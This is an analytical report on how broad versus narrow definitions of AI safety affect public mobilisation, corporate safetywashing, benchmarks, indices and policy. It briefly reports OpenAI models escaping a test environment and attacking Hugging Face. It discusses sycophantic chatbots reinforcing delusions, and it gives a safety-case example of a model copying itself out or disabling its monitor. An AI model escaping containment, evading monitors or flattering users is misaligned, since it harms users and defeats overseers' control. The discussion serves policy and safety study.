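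In Seismic's research, concern about loss of control appears to have fallen even as campaigners have talked about it more. That could be because the message alienates people or because they have become used to AI. In the same research, 70% wanted humans to keep control of decisions, but people can want this on principle without expecting to lose control.

Existential risk came last among the public's worries in Seismic's poll, but people who put jobs first may still be worried about extinction. Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 came closer than the poll to measuring what people would do. It compared participants' willingness to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top score was exactly 100, the researchers probably scaled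 the index to the most effective topic, in which case 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers were willing to act.

The trial is good evidence that extinction is a poor topic for mobilising the British public. It is weaker evidence that the topic alienates people, which would mean that reading about extinction left them less supportive of AI safety than reading nothing. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more concerned about it. It is therefore fairer to call the existential message unpersuasive as a call to action than to call it alienating.

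Even strong concern may not lead to action. People's top worry in Seismic's research was the replacement of human relationships, yet damage to relationships ranked well below job losses in Social Change Lab's index. The two samples differ, but other evidence also suggests that people act most readily on harms close to home. Around the time some 300 people marched in London for a pause, more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, though, and a request to stop one building is much easier to grant than a request to pause an industry.

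These results favour talking about visible harms, but they give little support to any particular definition of AI safety. The environment was the most mobilising topic in the trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute included it in AI safety, but many other broad definitions barely mention it. Campaigners can oppose a data centre because of its water use without calling water a safety issue. The rankings may also change quickly. Social Change Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' comments during the week when a scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok was most prominent.

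More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but a signature doesn't show that someone would abandon their usual party over the issue. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on nearly 1,800 policy questions. They found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect, while organised groups and wealthy people had much more influence. Widespread concern about AI may therefore change little unless someone organises it or politicians come to believe they will lose their seats if they ignore it.

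British law on children's safety online is a more hopeful precedent for the broad strategy, because a visible harm led to a law that has lasted and expanded. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. So far, though, it has expanded to cover more harms to people who use online services or appear in images on them. An advanced model that a company uses only internally has no public users, so it would be much harder to bring under the same law.

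## Does a broad definition let companies present product quality as safety?

A company that fully complied with the Online Safety Act could truthfully call its chatbot safer without having done anything about an advanced model that only its own staff use. Critics of a broad definition think companies will take advantage of this. A chatbot that insults customers, invents facts or embarrasses its maker loses money, so the maker would try to fix it even if it had no interest in AI safety. Companies have less commercial reason to work on loss of control, because that work can delay a launch and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not customers. If "safety" covers both kinds of work, a company can fill its safety report with fixes it was going to make anyway.

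Suppose a company reports ten safety improvements this year, eight to the accuracy and politeness of its chatbot and two to its safeguards against bioweapons. Next year it stops work on those safeguards and makes ten improvements to the chatbot. Its safety record looks just as good under a broad definition, but under a narrow one it would have no safety improvements to report.

Safetywashing of this kind doesn't have to be deliberate. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways it happens. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators publish flattering scores. Researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants. And people tend to accept whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes as safety research, even when they would otherwise consider it ordinary work on making models more capable.

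### OpenAI's teams in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety teams and safety features in the summer of 2026. In July it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, prepared to leave. Heidecke's work had included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader.

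In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the disagreement is over whether a team still exists, as nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams each handle one subject.

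Also in August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The timing gives critics of the broad definition a strong example, because these customer safety features arrived just as the company's work on catastrophic risk became harder to see. But nothing suggests that OpenAI cut that work to fund the teen features, and nobody appears to have lost a job when the Preparedness work moved. A biologist who works alongside the people building a model may even notice a danger sooner than one on a separate team.

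The episode does show a drawback of merging "ethics" and "safety" teams, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to do. Journalists notice when a company closes a separate team for catastrophic risk, but a company that has spread this work across several departments can reduce it without closing a team.

Careful safety reports do not prove that a company is careful. David Robinson, who wrote the reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed a culture of sprinting from launch to launch rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Few people are better placed to know what such reports leave out, though this is one former employee's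 judgement.

### Testing the safety tests

Ren and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of whether safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.
2. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
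3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's total on that combination is its capabilities score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the whole table.
4. They ran the models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability, which compares two rankings. It is 100% if both rank the models in the same order, around zero if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse.

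To judge what counts as a high correlation, they compared the capability tests with one another and found an average of 67.5%. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation measures little that an ordinary capability test would miss. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used to study scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
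| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used to study scalable oversight) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
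| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capabilities score. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model. The results were much the same when Ren and colleagues replaced the capabilities score with the amount of computing used in training.

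The results do not favour the narrow definition. Scalable oversight and alignment are central concerns of people worried about catastrophe, yet their benchmarks are among the easiest to use for safetywashing. A company that ignored bias could still present a better GPQA score as progress towards supervising superhuman systems. Most tests of bias, a typical concern of the broad definition, correlated only weakly with general capabilities.

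The choice of test within a subject also matters. One version of BBQ, a test of bias, asks questions about people that the text does not answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. A second version, included for comparison, gives the answer in the text, so it is mainly a reading test. Its correlation with capability is 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting this second version as a measure of safety.

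Calibration shows how two reasonable metrics can give opposite impressions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. The first part measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model gets more accurate. A model that always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that always says it is 95% sure but is right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.0925. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, compared with 20.1% for a metric based on the first part alone.

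Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, for machine learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can show to be separate from general capability. This definition is neither broad nor narrow, since it would include resistance to jailbreaks and many kinds of bias but leave out much of what researchers now call truthfulness or scalable oversight. It would also change over time, because a problem would drop out once larger models solved it.

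### What a high correlation leaves open

A property can matter a great deal even if it improves with every new model. A patient who gets the right dose from a chatbot is safer, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger model. The correlation with model capability is a reason to doubt that the company made, or needs to make, a special effort, but it isn't a reason to think wrong doses are harmless.

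The company has not necessarily become safer overall, either. The same growth in capability that reduced errors also gave models more knowledge useful for weapons. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a research topic, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to use today's model.

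A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models at random wouldn't correlate with capability either. And a high correlation across many models doesn't mean that every improvement comes from capability. If a developer tests a model before and after safety training, an improvement is some evidence that the training worked. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of testing this way would last, because researchers in other areas have drifted away from similar norms.

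Later work supports Ren and colleagues' general warning but makes individual correlations look less certain. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Accuracy on all records correlated 71% with MMLU scores, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated only 16%. The second correlation was 85% when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26, so a difference of a few points in their table may not mean much.

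R-Judge's official score also has a serious flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. All five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, one of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, had the safest score. The score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe because it cannot complete the task.

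*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Companies can therefore make safety progress that isn't just a by-product of better models, and they can show it if they choose suitable tests.

### How a narrow definition can protect companies

A narrow definition gives companies a different way to look responsible. If only catastrophe counts as safety, a company can lay off the people who deal with harassment, scams and suicidal users without reducing its safety work. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson criticised fit this pattern, although the timing of the cuts alone does not show that the money went to AI safety. The incentive is plausible because a company can discuss a future disaster at little cost, whereas complying with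 a rule about its current product costs money immediately.

This is also why Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a focus on future catastrophe to help developers resist regulation, though they mention it only briefly and give no example. They similarly worry that if AI safety is treated as a branch of engineering, a company could claim to take safety seriously while ignoring theoretical and social research that engineers don't do. A company can ignore whatever a restricted definition excludes, and it can choose which parts of a very broad one to emphasise.

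Companies also lose useful experience when they cut trust and safety staff. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, by a practitioner with fifteen years in the field, compares the public anger at social media companies in 2018 with recent chatbot scandals, including a Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sexualised conversations with children. The practitioner thinks such lapses were foreseeable. A company that had kept its child protection specialists would have been better able to foresee them.

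### The state lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said ChatGPT was "coaching people to commit suicide". Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and there were dozens of private suits.

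No court has ruled on the states' claims. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry, though no system can be perfect, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*).

If even some of the allegations are true, "product quality" is a poor name for the problem. A suicide is as serious as any harm that traditional safety engineers recognise. Help with a mass shooting is misuse, like help with a bioweapon, though on a much smaller scale. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the legal complaints also extend beyond conversations with vulnerable users.

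The allegations also weaken the assumption that companies will fix product harms for their own reasons. Companies have a reason to fix a rude chatbot because it drives customers away, but a flattering one may keep them talking. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so we shouldn't expect larger models to fix it. Their benchmark tested whether models repeat a user's preferred answer, not whether they encourage delusions, and the models are now old. Still, sycophancy looks like a social harm that both commercial pressure and technical progress could make worse. That makes it more like the neglected risks that critics of a broad definition worry about than like a typo in a chatbot's answer.

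The work a company would do anyway depends on the law as well as the market, because lawsuits can make the harm expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the cases followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. After a few such payments, a company would have a strong financial reason to protect teenagers, and work that once went beyond its interests would become ordinary risk management.

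Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that the states did not need to call any of this AI safety. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains that they relied on consumer protection laws, which are not specific to AI. But part of the case concerns the word "safe", because Bird accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. If everyone understood "safe" to mean only "unlikely to cause a catastrophe", that claim might be true even of a chatbot that had talked a child into suicide. So although a broad definition lets a company advertise more of its work as safety, it also gives courts and customers more grounds to challenge those claims as false.

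### What companies should have to disclose

Companies can benefit from either definition, so it is more useful to ask what information they would have to publish for outsiders to detect evasion. That information depends on the kind of evasion.

| Evasion | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Reporting a gain in capability as a gain in safety | The benchmark's correlation with capability, and scores for the same model before and after safety training |
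| Using product improvements to cover neglect of catastrophic risk | Staff, money and computing power spent on each risk every year, and results of dangerous-capability tests, including for models in internal use |
| Using talk of catastrophe to cover neglect of users | Estimates of how many users encounter serious harm, by age and severity, and the staffing of trust and safety |
| Choosing only flattering tests | Every safety test the company ran, the score that a trivial strategy would get, and the risks it did not test |

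Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability. That would have alerted readers to the reading-test version of BBQ. Wang and colleagues would add what the score measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. Readers who knew that calling everything unsafe scores 0.69 on R-Judge would see that a model scoring 0.70 had barely done better.

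Few benchmarks help with the last row of the table. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks under a broad definition and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. Just 34% listed the risks they left out. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, so a company could often count a mild insult and instructions for suicide as one failure each.

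Yu and colleagues also suggest estimating how often users encounter a harm by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests in a test on self-harm. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of queries were of this type. Multiplying the 2.2% that the model did not refuse by 0.05% gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries. At those rates, a chatbot that received a billion queries a day would fail to refuse about 11,000 self-harm requests daily. A company would much rather publish the 97.8% refusal rate than the daily number of failures, although both describe the same model.

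A company can inflate its figures on safety staff and spending by moving engineers into a "safety" team without changing what they do. More detailed figures are harder to misrepresent, such as how many people spent most of the year testing for biological risks, or how many reviewed conversations about suicide. Auditors would need access to employees and internal records to check these figures. With this breakdown, someone who cares only about catastrophe could look at the first number and a child-safety campaigner at the second, without either having to accept the company's definition of safety.

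## Can a broad definition mislead policymakers about which risks have fallen?

Detailed figures won't help a minister who looks only at the overall score. Suppose a government's advisers score AI systems every year on four subjects, with 100 meaning the best protection, and publish the average as an "AI safety score".

| Subject | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 60 | 95 |
| Bias | 60 | 90 |
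| Privacy | 60 | 85 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 30 |
| **Average** | **55** | **75** |

Under a broad definition, the headline "AI safety rises by 20 points" is correct even though protection against losing control of advanced systems has got worse. A minister who associates "AI safety" with keeping those systems under control will think that the danger of losing control has receded, and might turn down a request for more loss-of-control tests or let companies skip them.

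Giving loss of control more weight would help less than one might expect. Let w be its share of the total, and let the other three subjects divide the rest equally. Those three rose by 30 points on average and loss of control fell by 10, so:

change in the score = 30 × (1 − w) − 10 × w = 30 − 40w

The overall score falls only if w, the weight on loss of control, is more than three-quarters. Advisers who gave loss of control half the weight would still report a rise of 10 points. They could instead publish the lowest of the four scores, which fell from 40 to 30, but that would hide large improvements in the other three.

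A narrow score can mislead in the opposite direction. If we reverse the same figures, protection against loss of control improves from 30 to 40 while toxicity, bias and privacy all get much worse. A score that covered only loss of control would show AI becoming safer in a year when insults, discrimination and privacy breaches by AI systems affected far more people. A minister who relied on that score might cut the budget of the office that handles discrimination complaints.

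Even under a narrow definition, a combined score can hide a catastrophic risk. If safeguards against bioweapons rose from 40 to 90 while protection against loss of control fell from 40 to 30, their average would rise from 40 to 60. The mistake comes from combining unlike risks under one name, and a broad definition makes it more likely because it covers more of them. A separate score for each risk can also mislead, because protection can stay level while the danger grows if models become more capable and their safeguards do not improve.

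### Overall and existential grades in the AI Safety Index

The nearest real equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies in July. It treats safety broadly, with 37 indicators that include privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, military work and plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, and each expert could choose how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. Existential safety, which covers strategy,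 internal monitoring and research for controlling future systems, therefore counts for one-sixth of the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
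| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The existential safety score has only a weak effect on the overall grade. On the index's scale, a D+ is worth 1.3 to 1.7 points, so Anthropic's other five domains must average about 2.9, a B−. If the reviewers had given Anthropic a zero for existential safety, its overall score would have dropped to about 2.4, still a C+.

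For comparison over time, the figures below come from two earlier editions, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its July 2025 edition. Each cell gives the overall score, then the grade for existential safety.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, D+ | 2.64, D | 2.66, D+ |
| OpenAI | 1.32, D− | 2.10, F | 2.28, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, D | 1.76, D− | 2.01, D |

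Between the first two editions, all three companies' overall scores rose while their existential safety grades fell, as in the invented example. A year later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had returned to their 2024 grades for existential safety, and OpenAI had risen above its 2024 grade. Anthropic's overall gain since 2024 came from higher grades for its safety framework, governance and openness. Its grades for risk assessment and current harms did not change.

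These comparisons are rough because the institute changed both the indicators and some of the reviewers, so a one-step drop in a letter grade could reflect a stricter panel. But an unchanged D+ may understate how much the danger has grown. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system without human guidance, so a plan that earned a D+ in 2024 would have much more dangerous capabilities to control.

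There is little sign that the overall grades misled anyone. The institute's main findings included that existential safety was the industry's weakest domain. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, mentioned both Anthropic's first place and the failure on "existential" threats. The headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) erred the other way by calling the December 2025 edition "an existential safety index", although most of the index is about other things.

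Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. A panel less worried about superintelligence might have graded the companies' plans more generously, which would narrow the gap between the overall and existential grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

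The institute also admits that companies control most of the evidence and that it cannot verify their claims. Its grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmarks, which it thinks probably understate harms such as suicide and AI-associated psychosis. One reviewer considered the industry's definition of dangerous capabilities too narrow and "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". A company might therefore look better than it should on present harms as well as future ones.

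### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a test of whether a broader agenda leads officials to think that the original risks have fallen. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first summit, was already broad enough to annoy Tasioulas. It calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". But it also warns that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and it sets a separate agenda for those risks, so a reader is unlikely to mistake progress on bias for progress on bioweapons.

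The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to safety, yet its commitments on severe risks were more specific than Bletchley's. In a statement that appears in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers named two dangerous capabilities an AI system could have: helping people make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

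According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU signed that statement, and 16 companies made separate commitments. The companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, called the agreements the beginning of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda". This was fair, because the countries and companies had promised to do more about the risks that worried them at Bletchley.

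Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* describes President Macron as abandoning the focus on safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, the summit in New Delhi had seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 endorsing countries, including the United States and China. It has a passage on "secure and trusted AI" but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

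The companies' promises also became milder. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the companies agreed in New Delhi to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages. IAPS calls this a retreat from the Seoul commitments, but adds that those had achieved little, since several signatories had never published the safety frameworks they promised.

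If officials had presented New Delhi's agenda as progress on the original risks, we would expect them to have said that the world was now safer from loss of control or bioweapons. The closest example is from Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, who told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over two years "the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a rare risk, because even if the chance were 5% a year, two years would pass without one about 90% of the time.

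Singh's reasoning was poor, but he did not make the mistake in the invented score, because he did not cite progress on other harms. He also said that the risks remained and that the safety of advanced models was still "on the table". After the summit, India's state broadcaster celebrated an agreement about growth and social good in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). The article describes a different goal and does not claim that a danger has fallen.

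Several observers complained about breadth. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a group for international dialogue on AI safety, worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". *Reframing Impact*, by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, found the official themes unfocused. But if a broad definition of safety had drawn attention away from catastrophic risks, social harms should have received more of it. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* finds that the summits sidelined societal impact as well, in favour of innovation and national AI champions. The New Delhi summit replaced safety with commerce and development rather than broadening what safety meant.

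Hung (2025) comes closer to the worry about misled officials, arguing in *Breaking Down AI Safety* that people at summits without a clear agenda risk "conflating or misinterpreting distinct categories of risks", but names no government that has done so. There is therefore little evidence that a broad definition has misled policymakers in this way. The mistake would be easy to make, and overall and existential grades in one index did move in opposite directions for a while, but we have no documented case of a minister drawing the wrong conclusion.

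Researchers could get better evidence by showing one group of officials only the average from the invented score and another group the four separate scores, then asking both groups whether loss of control had become less likely.

Hung recommends keeping the summits broad but adding specialised groups and single-subject conferences. Lucia Velasco of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and her co-authors have proposed two tracks, one in which the leading AI countries and companies discuss the safety of advanced systems and one in which many more countries discuss how AI can serve the public. This would make the two subjects harder to confuse, but countries outside the smaller group would have little say over dangers that could affect them too.

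### Naming the risk

Lawmakers can avoid much of the confusion by writing down which harm they mean. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, does not depend on any general definition of AI safety. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

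- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A legislator who hears that companies are complying with SB 53's provisions on catastrophic risk can look up what that term covers. Sixty suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot would not meet the definition, because they are not a single incident. This would be a disturbing gap in a law that defined safety, but SB 53 defines only catastrophic risk, and other laws can deal with suicide.

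The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four "systemic risks" that makers of the most advanced models should always assess. They are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale manipulation of voters could count under the European list but would not meet California's definition unless it led to deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale. Comparing the lists is therefore more informative than comparing the labels "catastrophic" and "systemic".

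The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that the countries at Bletchley commissioned, shows that a document can use "AI safety" broadly and still treat risks separately. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with separate sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and effects on jobs. It does not combine them into a single score, so a minister can read about loss of control without learning or assuming anything about jobs.

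Naming a risk does not measure it. SB 53 specifies which dangers companies must address, but a company can address a danger badly.

### How a safety case ties the evidence to a harm

A safety case goes further than a list because it requires an argument about a particular system. Its author has to do three things:

1. State a claim that identifies the system, its use, its setting, the harm in question and how much risk of that harm is acceptable.
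2. Divide the claim into smaller claims that together would make it true.
3. Give evidence for each of the smaller claims.

Suppose a company wants to let a model write code on the company's research computers. The company could claim that, while the model does this work over the next six months, the risk that it will copy itself to outside computers or switch off its monitoring will stay below an agreed level. Claiming only that "the model is safe" would be useless, because nobody could say what evidence would count against it.

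To support this, the company might argue that network barriers would stop most escape attempts and that staff would notice the rest in time to shut the model down. Its evidence could include tests in which another team tells the model to try to escape, and records of how quickly staff respond to alarms. A reviewer can then challenge any step. If the alarms rely on a monitor that the model can disable, the argument fails no matter how good the barriers are otherwise.

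A toxicity score of 95 would not support any step of the case about loss of control, so the company could not use it to make up for weak monitoring. The company would need a separate case that the model was acceptably safe for customers to talk to, and a regulator could accept that case while rejecting the one about loss of control. The two results would not be averaged into a single score that a minister could misread.

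The claim has to be so specific because Fearnley and Habli take their definition of safety from safety science, where safety depends on how and where people use a system. A safety case for a model used as a translation tool would therefore not cover the same model controlling laboratory equipment. Engineers also have no universal standard for acceptable risk. They set one for each industry and application, which involves value judgements. An author who writes "acceptably safe" has to defend those judgements, while anyone who reports only a general safety score can avoid doing so.

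Companies could still misuse safety cases. A developer could write an excellent one about offensive language and leave out bioweapons. Regulators can prevent this only by specifying which claims they require, which means drawing up a list of risks again. Loss of control is also much harder to quantify than the failure of a railway signal, because engineers have long records of signal failures. If a safety case argues neatly about an unprecedented event, readers may mistake a guess for a measurement.

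### What a list leaves out

People who prefer a broad definition object that a list covers only the harms its writers thought of. The history of the AI Safety Index supports them. In 2026 the institute added one indicator for serious incidents and another for military use. By then, families had sued AI companies over suicides, and several companies that once banned military work were seeking defence contracts. Each change made the index more complete, but it came after the problem had appeared and made scores harder to compare with earlier ones. One reviewer saw the same weakness in the companies, which test for certain dangers with "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

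Lists can also miss harms that arise when risks combine. For example, someone might use AI to design a dangerous virus while AI-generated falsehoods persuade millions to ignore medical advice. A safety case about bioweapons might assume that the public would follow instructions during an outbreak, and one about misinformation might assume that there was no outbreak. Each could look sound on its own, but together they would miss the disaster. The Bletchley Declaration hints at this problem when it warns that advanced AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation".

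A broad definition gives officials a reason to keep looking for such harms, but they can also write that duty into a list. The EU's code calls for developers to look beyond its four named risks for other large-scale threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The advisers in the invented example could similarly publish the four scores without an average and add a line for new and combined harms. That line would need a description instead of a number, because nobody can score a harm they have not yet identified.
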